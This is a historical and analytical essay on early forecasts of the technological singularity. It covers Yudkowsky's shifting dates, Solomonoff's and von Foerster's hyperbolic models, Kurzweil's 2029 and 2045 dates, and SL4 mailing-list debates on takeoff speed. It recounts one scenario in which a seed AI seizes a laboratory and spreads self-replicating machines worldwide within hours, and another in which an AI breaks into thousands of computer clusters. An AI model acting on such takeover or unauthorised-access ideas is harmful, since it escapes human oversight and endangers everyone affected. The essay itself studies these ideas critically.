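The series also affected what people meant by "singularity". In December 1999 Michael Swaine, a columnist for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, described the Singularity in terms of the rapid pace of change and graphs of steeply rising processing power. Yudkowsky objected in the magazine's *Letters* column in March 2000, explaining that Vinge had borrowed the word from black holes, where the known laws of physics break down, to describe the difficulty of predicting a future with minds greater than one's own.

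According to Yudkowsky, two other ideas had since become attached to the Singularity. The first was that extending graphs could give its date. The most famous projection matched Moore's law to the brain's processing power and gave 2035, which he now considered "obsolete, on both counts". Others gave 2040 for control of materials at the atomic level, or looked for the year when life expectancy would start to rise by more than a year per year. The second idea concerned what would happen after the Singularity. Some people, including Yudkowsky, had "half-seriously speculated that the function goes to infinity". The two ideas had then "heterodyned", a radio engineering term for mixing two signals to make a new one, and produced a belief in futuristic graphs that go to infinity "on any grounds whatsoever".

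This describes the confusion well, but Yudkowsky left out his own part in it. His essay had put a projection from a graph within a few lines of growth to infinity, and the passage Hanson quoted from it gave the date as 2035. The word "half-seriously" may also partly reflect hindsight, since in November 1996 he had presented the series as numbered steps leading to the Singularity in about 2025, with no sign that he was joking.

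Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the infinity was his own idea. In *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999) he asked the Extropians whether anyone had suggested it before him. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) had done so in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, with a more detailed model. In Solomonoff's model, c is the combined size of the human and artificial computer-science community, with the human part equal to 1, and x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys:

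dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Spending at rate R adds artificial researchers, and the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose A so that a purely human community would double x every four years. If a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, c goes to infinity in about 11 years. This takes under five years with ten times the money and more than twenty with a tenth of it. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down near that point, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

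Solomonoff treated the arrival date separately from the speed of takeoff. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years to develop. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science could follow within about 10 or 15 years. It would then take about 10 years to build enough machines to match the whole computer-science community, and another 11 to go far beyond it. His takeoff therefore lasts about two decades however long the theory takes, and it is soft even though his equations go to infinity.

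### When one curve gives both the date and the steepness

Some forecasts do get the date and the speed from a single calculation. The simplest is a hyperbola,

N = C / (t₀ − t)

where N is the quantity that grows, C is a constant and t₀ is the date when N becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(t₀ − t), so a quantity with 50 years left grows at 2% a year and a quantity with ten years left grows at 10%. Each doubling uses up half of the remaining time. Anyone who knows t₀ therefore knows how steep the curve is at every point.

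In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve of this kind to the human population. In most population models, growth slows as numbers rise and resources run short. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that the human population might instead grow faster as it gets larger, because people can communicate and cooperate. They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a curve almost identical to the simple hyperbola, with a typical error of about 7%. Its t₀ was late 2026, give or take five and a half years. With some humour, they named the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. In his letter, Yudkowsky gave 2029 as the date of the same infinity, as an example of a graph that people easily confused with Vinge's Singularity although it had nothing to do with intelligence.

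The curve matched population growth well for decades. Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". From 1960, the next doubling was due in about 33 years, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was ahead of the curve in 1994. The doubling after that was due in about 17 years, which would have meant more than ten billion people by 2010, but the actual population was about seven billion. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break with the curve to around 2000, and on 13 November 2026 there were a little over eight billion people.

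That outcome refutes the curve as a forecast, even allowing for its margin of error. With t₀ in 2032, the formula would still require more than 30 billion people by now. A later t₀ also means slower growth at every earlier point, so choosing one changes the claim about speed as well as the date. *End of the world in 2026?* gives a t₀ of around 2100 as another reasonable fit if the exponent also changes, but that lowers the growth rate for 1960 from about 1.5% to 0.8% a year.

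Yudkowsky's series follows the same kind of hyperbola. At the end of each doubling, the machines' speed as a multiple of human speed is 4 divided by the number of years left. Von Foerster and his colleagues had nearly two thousand years of data on their curve, but Yudkowsky had none because his curve begins only when human-level AI exists. If human equivalence comes in 2041 instead of 2021, t₀ moves from 2025 to 2045 and the curve keeps the same shape. Hixson's view would have allowed a stricter test of the series. If the feedback had already been running in 2001, past computing speeds should also have followed the hyperbola, and a missed t₀ would have been evidence against the steepness as well as the date.

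## Yudkowsky's changing dates from 1999 to 2002

By 1998 Yudkowsky had stopped basing his date for the singularity on the growth of computing power, and the date changed considerably over the next four years. In January 1999 he gave 2025, and two years later he gave 2008. Some of his dates from this period were forecasts, while others were hopes or targets, and he included an estimate of how long the takeoff would last with only one of them.

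| When he gave it | Date | Stated length of takeoff | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | 2025, with a range of 2005 to 2040 | None | Forecast, of a Singularity or of the world's destruction |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Five hours, from 9 AM to 2 PM | Hope |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | None | Target |
| January 2001 | 2008, after earlier figures of 2035 and 2025 | None | Forecast, with a range up to 2020 |
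| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | None | Forecast for his own institute's project |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | None | Forecast |

Most of these dates are for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: What is the singularity?*, from July 2001, that this was what "Singularity" really meant. None of the dates is for human-level AI. He expected an AI to pass through human level so quickly that a separate date would have added little.

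Yudkowsky's forecasts look more consistent than they were because he reused the same years with different meanings. The year 2005 appears four times in the table. In January 1999 it was the earliest date by which everything might be over, a year later it was the target he would have preferred, and in 2001 and 2002 it was the low end of a forecast. The year 2020 also changed meaning. In 1999 it was when he expected AI to arrive without his help, and by 2001 it was the latest date he thought likely.

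### The dates of 1999

The January figure was a date for either a Singularity or the end of the world, so the forecast could have come true without any AI. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Major Technologies* that "one way or the other, it should all be over by" 2025. If the world ended, the cause would probably be nanotechnology, which here means machines that build things atom by atom. Such machines might copy themselves without limit and consume everything on Earth, a disaster that futurists called "grey goo", or the threat of them might start a nuclear war.

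Yudkowsky thought humanity's best hope was a "quick kill", meaning a seed AI that succeeded before nanotechnology arrived. Nanotechnology would supply enormous computing power, but he didn't expect this to produce a successful seed AI in time. He thought existing seed AIs would be too crude to use that power, and those designed for unlimited hardware would need months of debugging, during which somebody would destroy the world. Three years earlier he had dated human-equivalent AI from hardware alone, but he now expected software to delay AI even when hardware was plentiful.

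In September a correspondent asked Yudkowsky where his figure of 2020 came from, and objected that the brain contains a lot of software and specialised hardware that nobody understands. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity?* that he thought AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things". He hoped to have it done by 2005 by running things himself.

The following month, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" that described the takeoff hour by hour. Nothing much happens in it until 2007. By then people all over the world donate their computers' spare time to a charity on the eighth of each month, and the Singularity Institute, which didn't exist when Yudkowsky wrote the timeline, asks to receive January's donation. On 8 January 2008 its seed AI starts running. At 9 AM it breaks through a bottleneck and begins to rewrite itself. At 10 AM a "newborn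 Power", Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence, takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement. An hour later its machines are quietly reproducing throughout the atmosphere, and at 2 PM the Singularity occurs across the planet.

Most of those five hours are spent building things. The AI is already a superintelligence by 10 AM, so takeoff lasts less than an hour. That speed fits what Yudkowsky had argued in 1998, when he expected a seed AI to stall and then improve rapidly. He gave no such argument for the year 2008. The discussion covered the next hundred months, which ended in February 2008, and this may be the only reason he chose January 2008.

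Later the same day, he explained in *Re: The next 100 months* that "nothing much happens" meant no technology big enough to disturb the world order. He did not think the years before 2008 would be idle. He hoped for a long quiet period followed by a very sudden change, and wrote that this was how "we ought to run things". He attached a date to this preference about how to launch an AI, but didn't say how likely he thought it was.

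### A target set by nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a long web document, described how to get from the world of 2000 to a greater-than-human intelligence. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message announcing it on New Year's Day, gave 2010 as the target date, assuming that work started soon.

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted a whole industry to build most of it. Volunteers would write a programming language called Flare and a basic AI architecture called Aicore, and give both away. Companies would then use Aicore to find bugs and make software cheaper to write. They would fund and program improvements until Aicore could understand and rewrite any program, including its own. A central research project would turn the result into Elisson, the seed AI. He estimated the effort needed about $100,000 to begin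 and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years.

Yudkowsky treated 2010 as the probable deadline for getting AI into the world before more destructive technologies arrived. He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and that this target was "not the most likely date".

Yudkowsky explained in an appendix how he found the deadline. For each technology he estimated a "CRNS" date, short for "Current Rate No Singularity", which is when it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first. The urgent one was nanotechnology, which K. Eric Drexler, its best-known theorist, had predicted for 2015. Yudkowsky gave it a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He had since moved the 2012 midpoint to 2010 or earlier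 because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. His CRNS date for AI was 2020, so AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology unless somebody sped it up, which he thought was fairly easy to do with money.

The plan's 2010 date came from a forecast about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's forecast for AI, given in an appendix, was ten years later.

The plan also depended on a fast takeoff, although the estimate of the deadline didn't. Yudkowsky wanted an AI with "enough power to prevent catastrophe", and one that only matched a capable person would not have had it. He therefore needed the takeoff to finish, at T + D, in 2010 or earlier, and a ten-year takeoff would have used up all the available time.

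Yudkowsky argued for a short takeoff in a separate chapter on the plan's last stage. He relied mostly on his 1998 model of a self-improving AI. He added that Cro-Magnons were better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so he expected a sharp jump in programming ability around the human level. This is weak evidence, since nobody ever observed a Neanderthal's programming ability. Even if the comparison is right, it shows only that a better brain can do more, not how long an AI would take to design one. He also repeated his better argument from 1998, that the level of intelligence that evolution reached is a poor guide to where a self-modifying AI would stop.

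Yudkowsky thought there was very little chance that an AI would be only human-equivalent. Once a more intelligent one existed, he expected it to develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks. His argument in this chapter doesn't depend on the year. He even allowed for a delay near the end if the seed AI looked promising but no available computer was powerful enough. The researchers would then keep working and try again when a much better supercomputer became available.

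### What the missed deadline shows

The year 2010 passed without either a seed AI that could reach superintelligence or the nanotechnological weapons that were supposed to make 2010 a deadline. Missing the deadline doesn't show that Yudkowsky had expected to meet it, and he had said that the target was not the most likely outcome. He would have been "overjoyed" to have until 2020, and he thought a deadline of 2005 was possible to meet but "damned tenuous".

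He had also planned for missing 2010, which would have made no sense if he had been sure of the date. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space and a crude seed AI, designed in advance for the vastly faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. If there was a nuclear war, he wanted a record of AI research to survive somewhere like Australia. He thought a war might set civilisation back by ten or fifty years, after which the same race would begin again. As long as intelligent life survived, he wrote, there would be a Singularity "sooner or later".

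The missed target counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's judgment of what a project could achieve. He had called the plan plausible and thought the ideas he already had were enough to carry it out, though he expected to laugh at this in five years. But nobody really tried the plan. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note at the top of the document calling much of it obsolete. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages and might not need an industry, and the original plan became a fallback.

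Yudkowsky's forecasts did much worse than his target. He had given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and it did not arrive. He also expected AI by 2020 at the then-current rate of progress, but there was no human-level AI in 2020. Both forecasts were wrong about dates, regardless of the target he set.

### Four reasons for an earlier date

A year after announcing the plan, Yudkowsky was giving an earlier date with more confidence. Jim Fehlinger, a mailing-list member, recalled that Yudkowsky's date had first been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008. Fehlinger asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a software breakthrough or radically new hardware, and guessed software.

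Yudkowsky answered on 17 January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. He advised Fehlinger to keep paying the mortgage, since "the range still goes up to 2020", but he now considered 2025 ridiculously late. He gave four reasons for changing the date and didn't mention the speed of takeoff, though two of them also affect it.

**A small team could build the seed AI.** Yudkowsky had once imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build the seed AI as the culmination of everything programmers had learned. He later said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. This brings the date forward because a small team needn't wait for an industry to develop. It also makes a sudden takeoff more likely, because a first human-level AI that runs on a cluster a small charity can afford could rent or break into thousands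 of similar clusters, while one that needs every computer on Earth would have no more hardware to move to.

Only a year earlier, Yudkowsky had written that a project that tried to "go it alone" would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms. He changed his mind because he thought he understood seed AI better, but his reason depended entirely on a design he had not built, so he had no working program to show that his understanding had improved.

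**Matching the brain might take less computing power than it seems.** A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about 200 sequential steps in a second of thought. Yudkowsky argued that the brain makes up for this by doing an enormous amount in parallel at each step, and that a faster machine could do much of this work in sequence with far less hardware. A processor limited to 200 cycles a second would also need massive parallelism to run a spreadsheet, but desktop computers in 2001 ran at about a billion cycles a second. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude".

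Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the size of the cut. The argument is plausible for a chain of reasoning, where each step has to wait for the last, but much less plausible for vision, where the brain has to process many points at once. If he started from his 1996 figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second, the new estimate was 10¹³ or 10¹⁴, the higher of which is Moravec's figure.

The effect on takeoff depends on whether hardware or software is holding AI back. With a doubling every eighteen months, a cut of this size would move the date when computers match the brain from 2021 to somewhere between 2001 and 2006. If hardware were the only obstacle, human-level AI would arrive fifteen to twenty years sooner, but on machines that were only just powerful enough. If the software were instead ready in 2008, adequate computers would still be thirteen years away under the old estimate. Under the new one,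 they would already have existed for two to seven years, and the best machines would be between 2.5 and 25 times more powerful than the AI needed. The new estimate would therefore make an arrival in 2008 possible and also imply spare hardware for a faster takeoff.

**Nanotechnology was moving faster than expected.** Cognitive science, commercial AI, and the spread of the idea of the Singularity were too, to a lesser extent. Rapid progress in nanotechnology could bring AI sooner by providing better computers, and it made the race more urgent. Progress in the other fields could help people build the first human-level AI. In principle, an advanced nanotechnology industry would also speed up what came afterwards, because the AI would already have factories to use. But Yudkowsky expected an AI to develop nanotechnology for itself within days, so on his view a head start would save it very little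 time, and faster progress mainly affected when AI would arrive.

Yudkowsky had changed his question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension, and now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. A rough guess about a distant event was enough to answer the first question, but the second needed a cautious deadline, like the one in *The Plan to Singularity*. Switching questions this way can lead someone to give an earlier date without having learned anything about AI.

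Fehlinger had guessed correctly that Yudkowsky was counting on software. Only the third of the four reasons was about events that other people could check. In two years, Yudkowsky had moved his date from 2025 to 2008, and much of the change came from his confidence in his own design and from a new way of planning.

### Hard takeoff as a design assumption

Yudkowsky's expectations about takeoff speed hardly changed while his predicted date for the Singularity moved. In 1998 he expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after the first transhuman AI, and in August 2001 he expected a takeoff of a couple of weeks. Earlier that year, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length design for an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, gave the length as "weeks or hours".

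That figure first appears in a table of "conservative" assumptions. Yudkowsky used the example of a toll bridge to show that conservative assumptions can point in opposite directions. An accountant who wants a conservative estimate of revenue assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, because the worry is too little traffic. An engineer who wants to build a conservative bridge worries about too much traffic, and so assumes ten times as many people as expected, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

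Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to takeoff. A cautious futurist assumes that an AI will take months or years to surpass humans, but a cautious designer assumes that it will reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, rewrite its own architecture without human help, and leave no second chance to correct a serious mistake. A design that stays safe under those conditions would probably stay safe in a slow takeoff too.

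In Yudkowsky's table, the slow takeoff ends at "transhumanity", or slightly more than human intelligence, while the fast one ends at superintelligence, a much higher level, so their lengths don't measure the same change. Definitions of the terms also vary, since a takeoff of a few months is slow in the table but hard by LessWrong's definition.

A designer can assume a hard takeoff without believing it will happen. Yudkowsky compared an AI that runs a city's traffic, affecting a few million people, with one that could affect billions and the whole future of humanity. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, even a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as certainty of the first. If hard takeoff appeared only in this part of the work, it would be wrong to quote it as his forecast.

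But a few pages later Yudkowsky also predicted a hard takeoff. He wrote that he imagined an extremely powerful AI and an "ultrarapid takeoff", partly because this was the conservative assumption and had the highest stakes, but also "because I think it's actually the most likely scenario". He based this on recursive self-improvement and referred readers to his other writings on seed AI. Hard takeoff was therefore both a safety margin and a prediction. The bridge example supports only the safety margin, so the prediction depends on the argument from self-improvement.

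Out of caution, someone racing against nanotechnology should plan for an early deadline, and someone designing a safe AI should plan for a fast takeoff, even if neither is the most likely outcome. Caution affected Yudkowsky's date more than his assumption about speed. In 2000, his target date for AI was ten years earlier than his forecast, but he designed for the same takeoff speed that he forecast.

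### Where "2005 to 2020" came from

The best-known of these predictions dates from 2001. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the prediction that a "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", and counts it against Yudkowsky as a forecaster. The full sentence begins "Our best guess for the timescale" and refers to "our final-stage AI", so it describes what one team expected of its own project. The next sentence in the 2001 text calls the estimate only a guess that depends heavily on funding. The phrase "final-stage" fits the three-stage plan that the Singularity Institute adopted after July 2000.

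Yudkowsky's dates depended heavily on funding. Around this time he also wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur, but had a target date. He thought he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, and the Institute hoped to finish in about 2008. So 2008 was also a target, although his answer to Fehlinger had treated it as roughly when he expected the Singularity.

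By January 2002 he was giving the range as an unconditional forecast. In *Re: When Singularity?* he put the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, and more likely between 2008 and 2015. He later explained that the narrower range was his real guess, and that he got the wider one by moving its ends outward until it no longer seemed very likely that the Singularity would fall outside them. He did not base the ranges on a calculation of computing power or a schedule of work. The forecast was wrong, because he thought a date after 2020 was unlikely and the Singularity had not happened by then. Yudkowsky has since told visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

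The person Yudkowsky was answering in 2002 had believed that he predicted "a hard take-off Singularity in 2006", but had searched the archives and found a range of 2008 to 2025 from January 2001. Yudkowsky didn't recall the 2006 prediction. The range was probably also a mistake, since in his message to Fehlinger that month he put the upper end at 2020 and dismissed 2025, which was one of Fehlinger's older figures. The questioner had also combined a speed and a date in one phrase, and Yudkowsky corrected only the date.

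*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* also ties speed to date, putting the nearest-term predictions "for a hard take off" between 2005 and 2010 because AI and hardware might first be advanced enough by then. That is a reason to expect a takeoff, but not a hard one. Other predictions in the FAQ run to 2030. It adds that if no Singularity had happened by then, most singularitarians would think a disaster had probably prevented it, perhaps permanently. Anyone who reasons this way will blame a missed date on a disaster before questioning the forecast.

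## Kurzweil and the SL4 debate over speed

After 1998 Yudkowsky changed his date repeatedly but still expected a fast takeoff. Kurzweil, who reached a much larger audience, gave firmer dates and expected a slower change. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) put human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. Kurzweil defined the Singularity as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", which is much more than the arrival of machines smarter than people. He calculated the two years separately, so the sixteen-year gap between them was not itself a forecast.

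### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's 2029 date depended on forecasts of both hardware and software. He thought 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to reproduce the brain's functions, a hundred times Moravec's figure and a tenth of Bostrom's. The computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about once a year, so he expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and personal computers by 2020.

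But he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and expected researchers to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scans was also doubling every year. Researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought they would understand all of them in detail within two decades. He expected them to have software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with a computer couldn't tell it from a human.

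The software forecast is the weaker of the two, because sharper scans don't show how long it will take to understand what is in them. One of Kurzweil's best examples was a simulation of the cerebellum, with about 10,000 neurons, that learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye. The cerebral cortex, which handles planning and most conscious thought, mattered most, but he acknowledged that researchers knew least about it. He was extrapolating from the regions they understood best.

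For 2045, Kurzweil compared the computing power added worldwide that year with the combined power of all human brains. He estimated the latter at 10²⁶ calculations a second, assuming ten billion people.

| Period | What $1,000 buys (calculations a second) | Yearly spending | Power added in a year | Compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | $1 trillion | 10²⁶ | Equal |
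| Mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | $1 trillion | 10³⁵ | A billion times more |

Kurzweil thought the Singularity required a profound expansion of intelligence, and that a billionfold increase would qualify. He did not count the early 2030s because machines would then only match humanity's brains.

This calculation doesn't depend on when AI reaches human level. If computers first passed the Turing test in 2040, the table would still give 2045, and the gap between the two dates would shrink to five years. The 2045 date depends on how large an expansion counts as profound. If the two rows stand for 2032 and 2045 and growth between them is steady, the increase reaches a thousandfold in about 2036 and a millionfold in about 2041.

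The growth in the table is also much faster than the growth Kurzweil observed. A billionfold gain takes thirty doublings, or one about every five months for thirteen years. At the 2005 rate of one a year, they would take until about 2062. Kurzweil expected the pace to quicken because cheaper computing attracts more money for research. But he assumed that yearly spending would stay at a trillion dollars from 2030 on, a figure he considered conservative, so more money doesn't obviously explain the later growth. Better researchers might explain it, and he expected machines to improve their own abilities, but he didn't work out how much of the acceleration would come from this.

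### An era of consolidation

Kurzweil called hard takeoff "runaway AI". In this scenario, the first strong AI quickly leads to many more, which study and improve their own design, and each round takes less time than the last. He described his own view as "only slightly different". He accepted the logic but wrote that "we still need to consider the timing".

Kurzweil asked readers to imagine taking a hundred people from a shopping mall and telling them to improve human intelligence. They wouldn't get very far, even with the brain's design in front of them, and would probably have trouble building a simple computer. Making them think faster and remember more would not immediately help. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training would do better, he argued, and a machine equal to a hundred, then a thousand, then a million of them would eventually produce a rapid acceleration.

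A computer that had just passed the Turing test would be more like the shoppers than the engineers. It would need time to learn the engineers' skills and knowledge, so Kurzweil expected "an era of consolidation" after 2029, with rapid gains but no billionfold expansion until the mid-2040s.

This is a good argument for separating the Turing test from human-level AI in the sense used here, which includes the ability to do AI research. On Kurzweil's view, that ability comes some time after 2029, so takeoff lasts less than sixteen years. But he didn't estimate how long a machine would take to go from passing the Turing test to doing AI research, and for the mid-2040s he only referred back to the hardware calculation.

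Other parts of the book suggest that the training would be short. One of Kurzweil's companies had spent years teaching a single computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds. If one machine learned to design chips, every machine could have the skill almost at once. He also expected full nanotechnology around 2025, four years before strong AI, so his machines would not have to invent it before building better hardware. He wrote that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. The speed alone accounts for that, since a million hours is about 114 years.

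Kurzweil also quoted Good's argument and Vinge's "blink of an eye" passage at length in his first chapter, long before he explained why he expected the change to take longer. A reader could easily finish that chapter thinking all three men expected the change to be equally fast.

### "How Kurzweil lost the Singularity"

Yudkowsky had attacked the gap between Kurzweil's dates three years before the book came out. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called Novamente, had praised Kurzweil on SL4 for helping people understand the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 15 June, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, that Kurzweil didn't understand it himself.

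He reported two remarks by Kurzweil that he found "really bizarre". In an online chat with Vinge, Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI in 2029, but soon afterwards he gave 2040 as the year when the Singularity would start to "tear the fabric of human understanding". At a conference, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil answered, "Well, that's another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course."

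Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology". In Kurzweil's scenario, industry develops superhuman AI like any other product, then continues at the same pace. His timeline for Moore's law predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, and a decade later, that of a thousand. Computing power would double every year, the same rate as before machines could think.

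If computers match people in 2029 and the first doubling after that takes a year, Yudkowsky's doubling series reaches infinity in 2031. Kurzweil agreed on the 2029 date but expected the singularity to take another decade or more.

The remark about Moore's law could make sense if each doubling took twice as much work as the last, because industry would then need faster minds just to maintain the same pace. Kurzweil described something similar in his book: the engineers of a far more intelligent civilisation use all their intelligence to make computers ten times more powerful, and then ten times more powerful again. But he gave no reason to think the work would get harder at just the rate needed to cancel a millionfold gain in speed.

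By 2005, at least, Kurzweil accepted the feedback argument and expected AI to speed up progress. In his forecast, the doubling time fell from a year to about five months. Yudkowsky's description is therefore too strong for the book, but his question still applies. The shopping-mall argument may explain a few years of delay after the Turing test, but it doesn't explain why progress should speed up so little once machines are doing the engineering.

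Yudkowsky's complaint was partly about the date. He thought people might be able to build AI from a general understanding of intelligence before they could reverse engineer the brain, and that Kurzweil left this possibility out because it was harder to defend on television. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil rejected any suggestion that individuals could make the Singularity happen sooner, because it implied that the Singularity might not happen without them. This was a serious disagreement for Yudkowsky, who was trying to build a seed AI by about 2008, but it had nothing to do with what would happen after 2029.

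### Code or conversation first

A few months earlier, in *Re: Seed AI milestones (was: Microsoft aflare)* (February 2002), Yudkowsky had given a more general reason for distrusting curves like Kurzweil's. Returning to the contrast between evolution and a seed AI that he had drawn in reply to Hanson, he now called self-improvement "strong" when a mind redesigns itself and "weak" when the process doing the improving stays the same. Human evolution and the growth of human culture were both weak in this sense, and both had been roughly exponential.

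He concluded that past exponential growth doesn't bound the speed of strong self-improvement, which could be slower than the old trend in its early stages and faster in its later ones. This conclusion is more cautious than his argument against Kurzweil in June. It removes a reason to expect a slow takeoff but provides no evidence for a fast one.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky discussed the speed of takeoff more directly later in June, in a thread called "How hard a Singularity?" and its offshoot, *RE: Seed AI (was: How hard a Singularity?)*. The central question in their disagreement was whether an AI would find it easier to understand human language or its own source code.

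Yudkowsky thought an AI would find code much easier than human language. An AI "lives right next to source code", he wrote, while human language is "in another galaxy". It can run thousands of experiments on code and use whatever concepts suit it instead of ones that evolved for human senses. Goertzel replied that most people can talk but can't program. He argued that ordinary conversation requires broad knowledge but fairly simple reasoning. A sentence saying that every man owns a dog for which every girl has a favourite pet name would be unusual in English, he said, but programmers deal with structures that complex all the time.

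Goertzel also expected an AI to learn ways of thinking by working with people. Mathematicians learn which strategies suit which proofs mostly by reading other people's proofs, since textbooks seldom explain this, and programmers learn similarly from other people's code. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could absorb such patterns, and predicted that "nothing will happen" unless the designer knew in advance how the learning would work. Goertzel said he did know, and that Novamente's general methods for learning procedures would handle it.

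The order in which an AI acquires these abilities affects how long takeoff lasts. If Goertzel was right, an AI would talk and learn from people well before it could drastically rewrite itself, and it might spend a long time near human level. If Yudkowsky was right, it would already be good at improving its own code when it reached human level in other respects, so it would pass through that level quickly. Goertzel acknowledged that the gap between human level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller if Yudkowsky's approach succeeded first, and Yudkowsky agreed.

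Goertzel then added that he thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future. So he accepted Yudkowsky's claim about speed but rejected his claim about the date. The language models of the 2020s learned to program largely from code that people had written, which is closer to what Goertzel expected. But this doesn't show how quickly an AI would improve once it could do AI research.

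### Hibbard's two delays

The same questions came up on SL4 in May 2003, during an argument about whether governments should regulate AI. Goertzel divided the participants into those who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who believed in a soft one. The first group expected a radical insight into AI design, followed by successful self-improvement in one particular system. The second expected people to approach "true AI" gradually, with time for regulation and peer review. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find that very reassuring.

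The two sides of his division are compatible, because a gradual approach to true AI happens before human-level AI exists, while self-improvement in one system mostly concerns what happens afterwards. People could spend fifty years getting gradually closer to human-level AI and still see a hard takeoff when they reached it.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, distinguished between the two periods in his reply, *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, and gave a different reason for the length of each. He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that "years or even decades" would then pass before the Singularity, by which he meant a time when intelligence rises very quickly to very high levels.

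He thought the machines would come late because nobody was making real progress on what he called the grounding problem. He argued that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. It also has to base its reasoning and planning on what it has learned. He thought this would require much faster computers than AI researchers were using.

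Hibbard thought the Singularity would come later still, because hard technical problems would remain after the first signs of intelligence and a machine would need a great deal of experience. Using intelligence well requires fine judgments about values, which people take decades to learn. A superintelligent machine might learn faster, but he thought it might also have more to learn, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

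Hibbard's case for a long takeoff would have been just as strong if someone had solved the grounding problem in 2004. His comparison with animals is only an analogy, but his point about experience is a better reason to expect delay than Kurzweil's shopping mall. A machine can read an engineering textbook as fast as its processor allows, but it can't make people react to its decisions any faster. The first machine would have to wait for those reactions, though later machines could copy what it had learned.

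Hibbard also explained why the length of takeoff mattered more to his argument than the date. If takeoff were too short for the public and the government to react, regulation would come too late. If they had time, he was sure they would act, because science fiction had taught people to fear intelligent machines. He doubted that anyone could hide such a machine for long in an open society full of whistle-blowers. He saw no need to regulate until a project achieved a breakthrough, so people who disagreed about the date could still accept his policy. The government would have time to write laws after the breakthrough if takeoff began in 2008 and lasted twenty years, but not if it began in 2050 and lasted a week.

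### Three schools

Yudkowsky later developed his disagreement with Kurzweil into a classification of views about the singularity. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), published on the blog of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), gives each school a "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
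| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Change follows smooth curves that show fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive | Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
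| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

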